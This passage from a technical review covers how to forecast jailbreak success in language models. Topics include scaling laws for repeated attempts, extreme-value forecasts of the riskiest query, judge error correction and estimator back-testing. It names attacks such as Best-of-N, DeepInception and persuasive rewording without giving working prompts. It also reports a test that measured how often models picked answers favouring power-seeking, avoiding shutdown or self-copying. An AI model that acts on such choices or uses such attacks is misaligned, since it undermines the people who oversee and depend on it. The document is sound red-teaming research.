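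Biroli compared the log-normal and Beta distributions on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests. Each attempt added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. The log-normal fit used 100 noisy versions of each request with 300 answers to each, and the test extended to 10,000 versions with one answer each. Beyond the range of the fit, the log-normal forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The Beta forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and 2 on the larger one.

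The main judge in this comparison was poor. In a human audit of the smaller model's answers, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose flags were right 79% of the time, and the log-normal distribution still forecast better. The log-normal distribution has not been shown to forecast as well with only 100 answers per request, or on larger models.

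Hughes and colleagues published success rates that allow a rough check on commercial models from 2024. The last two columns show the exponent implied by how much the unbroken share falls with each tenfold increase in attempts.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Exponent, 100 to 1,000 | Exponent, 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
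| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The exponent rose for five of the six models. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose levelling-off Hughes and colleagues attribute to corrections made during human grading. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, keeping the exponent from the first step would have forecast 58% at 10,000 attempts, about five points too low.

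This pattern favours Biroli's view but does not prove it. The Beta law also has a rising exponent until N is much larger than β. The formula Hughes and colleagues used, which takes the logarithm of the success rate, also fits the Gemini 1.5 Flash figures, with the same exponent of 0.29 in both steps.

### Whether the power law turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that some attacks eventually do much better than a power law. Under an assumption about how many requests are close to the safest one, they prove that the unbroken share approaches

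C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν corresponds to α, and μ depends on the safest request. If the risks extend down to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a nonzero risk, the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, if the lowest risk is one in 1,000 per attempt, the chance that all 10,000 attempts at a given request fail is at most about one in 22,000.

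In experiments by Halder and colleagues, success over repeated attempts followed a power law when no attack text was added. When attack text was added, the share of requests not yet jailbroken fell much faster for weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law. The researchers conclude that a strong enough attack has some chance of succeeding on any request.

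Biroli's simpler explanation is that every finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the expected unbroken share depends almost entirely on that request. If each attempt has a risk p of breaking it, the expected unbroken share of a 400-request set after N attempts is about (1 − p)^N/400. This falls exponentially with N even if the wider population has no minimum risk.

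To test this, Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. The curves for larger subsets turned exponential later. A true minimum risk would instead limit how far the turn could move as the set grew. The result is good evidence that the turn in Biroli's data came from the size of the request set, but it does not show the same for Halder and colleagues, who used different attacks and models.

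The exponential ending is real for a fixed benchmark, because the benchmark has a hardest request. Extending it to requests outside the benchmark would be an error, because some of them may be much harder to break.

### What SABER's interval leaves out

SABER calculates the confidence interval for the anchored forecast from the standard error (SE) of α. For a 95% interval, the tester puts α − 1.96 × SE and α + 1.96 × SE into the anchored formula. In the worked example, with 159 requests and 100 attempts on each, the SE is about 0.04, which gives an interval of 76% to 83% at 1,000 attempts and 86% to 93% at 10,000.

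This interval covers error in α but assumes that the Beta distribution is correct. The true rate at 10,000 attempts would be outside the interval if a fifth of the requests were unbreakable (78%) or if the log-normal distribution were correct (98%). Testing more requests in the same way would narrow the interval but might not move it closer to the true rate. The interval also assumes that the measured 60% is exact, which understates the uncertainty for requests beyond the benchmark.

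One remedy is to fit several plausible distributions and report the range of their forecasts. Another is to continue testing only the unbroken requests, since their forecasts differ between distributions. In the example, 64 of the 159 requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts each. By 1,000 attempts each, we would expect about 31 of the 64 to break under the Beta distribution, 22 if a fifth of all requests are unbreakable, and 43 under the log-normal distribution. Chance would typically change each number by about four. The extra testing takes at most 57,600 attempts, and fewer if the tester stops at each request's first success.

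## Forecasting the most dangerous query in a larger deployment

Forecasts for repeated attempts cover requests the tester already has. Most queries in a deployment will be new, and some may be far more dangerous than any in the test. Suppose a tester has measured the risk of 1,000 queries from an attack distribution, and the highest is 0.0001. The highest risk among the next 100,000 queries depends on the upper tail of the risk distribution, where the tester has almost no data.

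Extreme value theory deals with this kind of problem. Hydrologists, for example, use it to estimate the size of a once-in-1,000-year flood from 100 years of records.

### Three kinds of tail

The average of many independent draws usually follows a bell curve, whatever distribution the draws come from. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the largest draw. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to the Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull family.

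A closely related result is often easier to use. Take only the draws above a high threshold u, and let y be the amount by which a draw exceeds it. For a high enough threshold, y approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets the shape of the tail:

- If ξ is above 0 (Fréchet), the tail is heavy and has no upper limit. Each tenfold increase in the sample raises the typical maximum by more than the last one did.
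- If ξ is 0 (Gumbel), the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each tenfold increase raises the typical maximum by the same amount.
- If ξ is below 0 (Weibull), no draw can exceed u − σ/ξ, and the maximum approaches this ceiling in ever smaller steps.

According to *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), a low threshold leaves more draws to fit, but the formula may not yet describe them accurately.

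A query's risk is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so ξ cannot be positive for the raw risks. Even with ξ at 0, a line fitted to the raw risks would pass 1 if extended far enough. Testers usually avoid this by converting the risks to an unbounded scale before fitting.

### A straight line through ten scores

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a forecast that gives each query the score

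ψ = −log(−log p)

where p is the query's risk and the logarithms are natural. A risk of 0.000001 has a score of −2.6, a risk of 0.5 has a score of 0.4, and a risk of 0.99 has a score of 4.6. The score has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast on this scale converts back to a risk between 0 and 1.

They assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

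log S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. The tester takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and estimates the share of queries above each one from its rank. Ordinary least squares then gives a and b.

Now let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share of queries above Q is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, solving for Q gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

The solution printed in the paper has log n − b, which is a sign slip. Converting the score back to a risk gives

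−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail because of an analogy with model training. When developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of that power. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so the same pattern might hold. The analogy justifies trying a straight line, but tests have to show whether it fits.

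### A worked forecast

Suppose the top 1% of queries have a risk of at least 0.000001, and the top 0.1% have a risk of at least 0.0001. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 at one query in 100 to 9.2 at one in 1,000. Reducing it by another third gives 6.1 at one in 10,000, a risk of 0.002, and doing so again gives 4.1 at one in 100,000, a risk of 0.017. The corresponding line has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast at 10,000 queries would be a risk of 0.99.

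The table shows how changing one input affects the forecast. The last two rows use the original risks but replace the straight line with a slightly lighter or heavier generalised Pareto tail.

| Change to the example | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries | 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.065 |
| Top 0.1% have a risk of at least 0.00005 | 0.0008 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| Top 0.1% have a risk of at least 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.14 |
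| ξ = −0.2 | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Doubling or halving the risk at the top 0.1% changes the forecasts by a factor of two to three. In practice, the estimate of that risk could be off by much more than a factor of two. With 1,000 queries, the tester's best evidence about the top 0.1% is the highest risk in the sample. If the line in the example were exactly right, that highest risk would fall between 0.000014 and 0.004 in 90% of samples. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this noise but does not remove it.

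The tail shape ξ matters even more for long forecasts. With ξ at −0.2, no query ever has a risk above 0.01, while with ξ at 0.2, the most dangerous of a million queries usually succeeds. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard formula for the error in an estimated ξ, about (1 + ξ)/√k for k draws above the threshold, which is roughly 0.3 for ten draws. Jones and colleagues avoid this error by fixing ξ at 0, but their forecast then depends on that choice.

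### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities.

Worst-query risk is the highest risk among the n deployment queries. The forecast is the risk level that each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding. Even if the tester knew this level exactly, the forecast would be too low in 63% of deployments, because at least one of the n queries would exceed it. Worst-query risk also varies by chance between deployments. In the example, it would fall between 0.007 and 0.09 in 90% of deployments of 100,000 queries, even if the tester knew the line exactly.

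Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk is above a chosen threshold. The tester finds the n at which the forecast reaches the threshold, and the frequency is 1/n. In the example, one query in 2.6 million has a risk above 0.1. This figure is very sensitive to the inputs, becoming one in 510,000 if the risk at the top 0.1% doubles and one in 24 million if it halves.

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when every query gets one answer. Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulating a deployment, using the measured risks for ordinary queries and the line for queries rarer than any in the test. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. In the example, the top 1% of queries alone create a 12% chance of at least one harmful output in 100,000 queries, although the forecast for the worst query is 1.7%.

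### Results on Anthropic's models

The misuse tests used the 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues randomly divided them into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and mock deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet had safety training.

For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set instead of a line to the top ten. They call this the log-normal method because it treats −log p as log-normal, whereas Biroli's model of repeated attempts treats p itself as log-normal.

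The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The misaligned answers in the last two rows come from a separate multiple-choice test.

| Forecast | Line through ten scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
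| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answers | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line was more accurate on every measure. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average.

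The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, with 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of ten, but that figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% covers all the sizes tested, including evaluation sets of 100 queries. Larger evaluation sets reduced the average error for worst-query risk, from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

A developer would usually rather overestimate the risk than underestimate it. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Even a perfect value for the one-in-n risk would be too low 63% of the time, so the line was too high on average. Jones and colleagues note that the overestimate grows as the forecast gets longer.

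For the misaligned answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Each prompt came with a two-option question about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The risk was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option. The errors for worst-query risk are small partly because a choice between two options seldom has a tiny probability. On questions where no evaluation prompt made the misaligned option more likely than not, the error rose to 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged the answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

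They also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A tester can generate many attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one, and wants to find the most dangerous query for a given budget. The forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

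### A fixed sentence in place of harm

In most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence of instructions for each substance in advance and measured the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. This takes one run of the model per query, but the same instructions in a different word order do not count. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of a keyword in the sentence given the words before it, which assumes that the attacker can write the start of the model's answer.

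A query's true risk can be far higher than the probability of one fixed sentence, and the distribution of true risk across queries may have a tail of a different shape. A query could make the model very likely to give instructions in its own words without making the fixed sentence any more likely.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used a measure closer to real jailbreak success. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where successes were scarce, and counted an answer as a success if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. The line's forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest risk in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When the highest risk was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the deployment, the line's forecast was above 0.5 three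 times out of four.

These risks were much larger than the sentence probabilities, which partly explains the smaller errors. With sampling, a query with no successes has no usable score. Selecting the ten highest measured risks also favours queries whose measured risk is too high by chance. If 1,000 queries all had a risk of 0.001, about five of them would give at least two harmful answers in 100, so their measured risk would be at least 20 times too high. The line would then predict more dangerous queries in larger deployments, even though every query had the same risk. Jones and colleagues suggest measuring the risks by importance sampling instead.

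### A forecast without a fitted tail

Angell and colleagues did use importance sampling to measure each query's risk, and then forecast new queries without assuming a tail shape. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ. For n new queries drawn independently from the same distribution, the at-least-one formula gives the chance that the worst one exceeds τ:

1 − F(τ)^n

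The test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, or 7,725 queries in all. A random 30% formed the evaluation set, and the other 70% stood in for the deployment. The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set at a range of thresholds.

This was a much easier task than a hundredfold forecast, because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The formula also cannot forecast a risk higher than any already measured, because F(τ) is 1 above the highest measured risk, which makes the forecast probability zero for a deployment of any size. In a random 30/70 split, the most dangerous query falls in the deployment set 70% of the time, and the formula then assigns zero probability to the deployment set's actual highest risk.

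The split also put paraphrases of the same request in both the evaluation set and the deployment set. The chance that all 25 versions of a request land in the deployment set is about one in 7,500, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had paraphrases in the evaluation set. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests. A test for new requests would have to keep all the paraphrases of each request in the same set.

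### Real prompts and underestimates

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026), Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line forecast on prompts from real users. They used 85,601 WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more or less predictable than smaller ones. The test was harsh, since the ten highest of 44 scores are almost a quarter of the sample and hardly count as a tail. An offensive first word is also only a rough sign of harm.

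Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecast's errors to several causes, which can push the forecast in opposite directions. One cause is the fitting procedure, which makes the forecast too high. The usual way of assigning ranks treats the top scores as less rare than they are on average, and fitting rank against score, instead of score against rank, exaggerates how fast the scores rise. Even with a perfectly straight tail, a forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the evaluation set would on average match the worst query of a deployment 460 times larger than that set. This bias may help explain why the line usually overestimated the risk in the original tests. The paper derives corrections that remove the bias exactly but leave the random error.

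Curvature in the tail is another cause of error. The forecast is too low if the tail is heavier than a straight line implies, and too high if the tail is lighter or has a ceiling. The direction of the error can change with the number of evaluation prompts. In a separate experiment on offensive first words with Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast for a deployment ten times larger was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000. Part of that change may be artificial, because the largest mock deployment drew 250,000 prompts, with repeats, from a pool of about 121,000. It could not contain anything worse than the pool's worst prompt.

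The most serious problem in forecasting jailbreaks is a rare type of query that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. Those scores may fit a straight line perfectly and still provide no information about the trick. This can happen even when the evaluation queries are drawn independently from the deployment distribution. A larger evaluation set helps only if it is large enough to include the rare type.

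### Letting the data choose the shape

A tester who doubts the straight-line assumption could estimate ξ from the data. Zhou tried this on toxicity scores and found three ways to get a false result. Zhou gave 30,000 prompts to each of four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, drew one answer per prompt, and had a classifier rate each answer's toxicity from 0 to 1.

An early trial on one model fitted the top 5% of scores from 2,000 prompts, or 100 scores. Adding noise to the model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard test showed no problem with the fit. But with 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models takes at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,400 prompts per model.

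The raw scores also gave values of ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean a heavy tail with no upper limit, an impossibility for scores that cannot exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log odds, log(s/(1 − s)), and raised the threshold to the top 1%, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. The choice of threshold caused the third false result. Two models appeared to have a real difference at one of five thresholds, but the difference vanished at the neighbouring thresholds.

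Values of ξ near 0 weakly support the Gumbel assumption. But the data are ratings of single answers, not query risks, and log odds differ from the −log(−log p) score when probabilities are small. It helps to fit the tail at several thresholds and report how much the forecast changes. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has only 50 in its top 5%, too few to estimate the tail's shape with any precision.

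### Changing the model to suit the forecast

No method of fitting the tail can reveal a type of query that is missing from the data. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that the simple forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small evaluation set and a large mock deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error on the mock deployment.

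The main language test was a game in which Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the model became much less likely to leak. On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first training attempts damaged the models so badly that most replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, but it reduced the overall squared error only by a factor of 3.2, which is less than a factor of two in the error itself.

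The training needs a deployment-sized set of scored queries that already includes the rare types, so it cannot prepare the model for a trick that nobody has collected. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a harder version of the game by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

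## Checking the judge and the estimator

A leaked password is easy to recognise, but harmful advice can take many forms, so an estimate of jailbreak risk depends on a judge. When the event is rare, even a small error rate in the judge can make the estimate badly wrong.

Suppose a model's true risk is 0.00001. The judge flags 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and one in 1,000 harmless outputs (its false-positive rate). In a million outputs, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 0.001, a hundred times the true risk, and over 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless.

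### The standard correction

Let s be the sensitivity, f the false-positive rate and p the true risk. The measured rate m is then

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

To use it, the tester estimates s and f from a calibration set of hand-labelled outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for errors in s and f as well as in m.

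The correction works well for common events but poorly for rare ones, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in f can be larger than the risk being estimated. In the example, the correct f of 0.001 gives a risk of 0.00001. An f of 0.0009 gives 0.00012, 12 times the true risk, and an f of 0.0011 gives a negative risk. With 10,000 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error of f would be about 0.0003, or 30 times the true risk. Reducing the standard error to half the true risk would take about 40 million labels.

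Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to film recommendations, where the false-positive rate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Some papers replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. In a safety test, such a zero could reflect a judge too inaccurate to measure the risk rather than a low risk.

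*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers prediction-powered inference, which starts from the average of the human labels on a sample of the model's own outputs and uses the judge's verdicts on a larger sample to reduce the error. But if the risk is one in 100,000, a few thousand labelled outputs will probably include no harmful ones, and the starting average will be zero.

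### Reviewing flagged outputs

It takes much less work to have people read everything the judge flags. In the example, they would read about 1,009 outputs and confirm 9. Dividing 9 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives 10 in a million, which is the true risk, with a relative error of about a third.

The reviewers have to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the harmless outputs would add about 10 false successes to the 9 real ones. Having two people read each confirmed output helps, as long as they don't make the same mistakes.

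Reviewing flagged outputs can't show what the judge missed. The 999,000 unflagged outputs in the example contain one harmful output, and a random sample small enough to review would almost certainly miss it. The tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity on harmful outputs from another source, perhaps a less safe version of the model, and assume that the judge detects the deployed model's harmful outputs equally well.

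With importance sampling, a single mistake by the judge can cause a far larger error. Suppose the true risk is 0.0001 and the tester draws 500 outputs from a proposal that gives harmful answers 20% of the time. Refusals are more common under the deployed model than under the proposal, so a typical refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal as harmful, the mistake adds 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true risk. A tester who can't review every flagged output should therefore start with those that have the largest weights.

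### How much judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight attacks, using 50 requests and three open models. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks. DeepInception sets the request inside nested fictional stories.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Fine-tuned classifier | Language model grading content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
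| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The classifier was much more lenient than the grading model on translated requests and much stricter on the other two attacks, so no single adjustment would make them agree. Without human labels for each response, the study can't show which judge was right. The grading model also wrote the persuasive rewordings, which may have affected its grades.

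*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) does have human labels. The study ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and used StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge to select outputs that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The labellers used a fairly broad definition of harmful, which included attempts to comply even if the information was wrong.

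Four other judges then graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. They would do much better on ordinary outputs, most of which are plain refusals. But a second automated judge would have to grade flagged outputs, so this result is a strong reason not to use one in place of human review. Agreement between judges was also weak evidence that a grade was correct, since one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on outputs that all the other judges got wrong.

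Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes. In one comparison, Best-of-N initially had the highest success rate of the attacks. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were really harmful. That adjustment can be too severe when a request has several flagged outputs, since only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. If each flagged output had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five would include at least one harmful output 71% of the time. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

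A proposal tuned to a judge can have the same problem, because the tuning rewards any output that the judge flags, even a harmless one. In the example with a million outputs, the ideal proposal for the judge's verdict would produce harmless outputs more than 99% of the time. Its estimate of 0.001 would very precisely measure how often the judge flags an output. Multilevel splitting can also fail this way if it copies partial outputs that the judge scores highly. The tester can reduce the problem by tuning with one judge and having people review the final draws, although the proposal may still miss harmful outputs that the tuning judge does not flag.

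### Checking the estimator

Even with a perfect judge, the estimator can be wrong. The simplest check is to repeat the whole procedure, including any tuning or training, with new random seeds. Estimates that differ by orders of magnitude are a clear sign of failure, as is one run far above the others. But close agreement doesn't rule out an error that all the runs share. This happened with GA-AMLS, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method for activations. Standard checks on its random steps also looked normal in runs that badly underestimated the probability.

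The share of runs that return zero is worth reporting separately. If an unbiased method returns zero in 90% of runs, the other 10% must average ten times the true risk, so a single run is unlikely to be close to the true risk. The tester also has to include the zeros when averaging. A low share of zeros shows only that the method usually finds some harmful outputs, which may all be of one kind.

For importance sampling, the tester should calculate the effective sample size from the harmful draws alone, because the harmless ones add nothing to the estimate. An effective sample size of 3 from 100 harmful draws means that a few outputs determine almost the whole result. The largest single weight can show the same problem. If one draw supplies 60% of the total, the effective sample size cannot be above 2.8, and most of the estimate may come from a refusal that the judge wrongly flagged. Harmful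 outputs that the proposal never produced, such as the answers in computer code in the earlier example, affect neither figure.

Direct sampling can independently check the estimate when successes are common enough. At a risk of 0.001, 100,000 direct draws would give about 100 successes, enough to reveal an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two. Direct sampling can also expose some errors in estimates of much smaller risks. If the method estimates a risk of one in a billion, but a million direct draws include a success, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because the chance of seeing a success would be only one in 1,000 if the estimate were right.

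Agreement on common events may not carry over to rare ones. On the two larger test models, for example, QLD, which recombines parts of activations, did better than GA-AMLS on common tokens but worse on the rarest ones.

To test the estimator on rare events, a tester can plant a failure of known frequency. For example, the software could use an unsafe copy of the model for one answer in 500,000, chosen at random. If the unsafe copy gives harmful answers half the time, this adds almost exactly one in a million to the risk. The probability of any text under the combined system is also easy to calculate, as importance sampling requires:

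(1 − 1/500,000) × deployed probability + (1/500,000) × unsafe probability

The tester runs the estimator with and without the planted failure. If the estimate rises by much less than one in a million, the method is missing the failure. The tester should plant several kinds, such as prose, code and answers in another language, and keep them secret from whoever tunes the estimator. Passing this test doesn't show that the method would find the model's own failures, which may be harder to find than the planted ones.

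### Scoring against known probabilities

To compare estimators, researchers use events with known probabilities, such as the tokens that Wu and Hilton counted over 4.3 billion prompts. They also need a loss, a formula for how bad each error is. Let p be the true probability and q the estimate. Four possible losses are:

- **Squared error:** (q − p)²
- **Squared log error:** (log₁₀ q − log₁₀ p)²
- **Itakura–Saito loss:** p/q − ln(p/q) − 1
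- **Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:** p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q

Parulekar and Liu introduced the SPB loss in July 2026. Its parameter α controls how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is 1.5, the loss is the same for a tenfold underestimate as for a tenfold overestimate, and when α is above 1.5, it is larger for the underestimate. A tiny constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With α at 2 and ε at zero, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss.

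The table shows the losses when the true probability is one in a million. The SPB rows use the ε values from the paper's main comparison.

| Loss | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, times a trillion | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Squared log error | 1 | 1 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| SPB, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1,065 |
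| SPB, α = 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 3 million |

Squared error is a poor choice for safety work because it penalizes an estimate of zero far less than a tenfold overestimate. Squared log error and Itakura–Saito loss can't score an estimate of zero. SPB loss can, but the penalty depends on ε. Making ε a hundred times larger would reduce the penalty of 1,065 to 103. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε, the order of GA-AMLS and QLD barely changed, but the scores of importance samplers, which often returned zero, changed a lot.

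A loss is called proper if a forecaster minimizes the expected loss by reporting the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a tester thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 100 million. The average is about one in 20,000, and reporting it minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Reporting one in a million, which is 50 times lower, minimizes the expected squared log error. Parulekar and Liu describe the SPB loss as proper, which is true if the factor p^(α−2) is left out. That factor depends on the unknown true probability, and when α is 1.5, including it makes one in a million the best report in this example too.

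The choice of α reversed the ranking of the two activation methods:

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| Two layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

At α = 2, QLD had a lower loss than GA-AMLS on all eight kinds of prompt for all three models. QLD tends to overestimate, while GA-AMLS sometimes produces severe underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is off by a factor of 1,000 has a loss of about 59 whether it is too high or too low. At α = 2, the loss is 992 if the estimate is too low and only 6 if it is too high, so a few severe underestimates can dominate the average.

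A developer who mainly fears missing a danger might reasonably prefer QLD. But with a high α, a method can score well even if its estimates are too high to be useful. At α = 2, a method that was always 100 times too high would have a loss of 3.6, lower than the loss of a method that was always ten times too low. Testers should therefore choose α before seeing the results, and report the typical size and direction of the errors alongside the loss.

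### Back-testing a forecast

The tester has no known probability to check a forecast for a larger sample against, but can test the method on a smaller scale, which is called back-testing. For example, before using 100,000 queries to forecast the result for 10 million, the tester could use 1,000 to forecast the result for 100,000, which is the same hundredfold step. The tester must fix the forecast, its interval and the scoring rule before seeing the larger sample. Rewordings of one request should all go in the same sample, or the test will be too easy.

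The tester then repeats this for different models, attacks and sets of requests, and counts how often the interval contains the outcome. A 95% interval should contain it about 95% of the time. The tester also checks how wide the intervals are, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome, and whether the misses are mostly in one direction.

Feng and colleagues' published results for SABER, their method for forecasting repeated attempts, show why this count is useful. They report five forecasts for each of 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. An interval of two standard deviations either side of the average forecast would have contained the measured rate in only 6 of the 12 combinations, and in five of the six misses the average forecast was too low. This is not SABER's own confidence interval, and the misses were small, but they show again that the spread between repeated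 runs can greatly understate the error.

Twelve forecasts are too few to measure coverage well, especially when they share the same 159 requests. Even 20 independent forecasts can reliably reveal only large problems. If the intervals covered the outcome 95% of the time, four or more misses in 20 would happen in only 1.6% of back-tests, so seeing that many would be good evidence of a fault. But if the true coverage were 90%, four or more misses would still happen only 13% of the time.

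A method that passes a back-test at 100,000 queries may still fail at 10 million, because both back-test samples may lack the rarest kinds of query.

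## When attackers depart from the tested distribution

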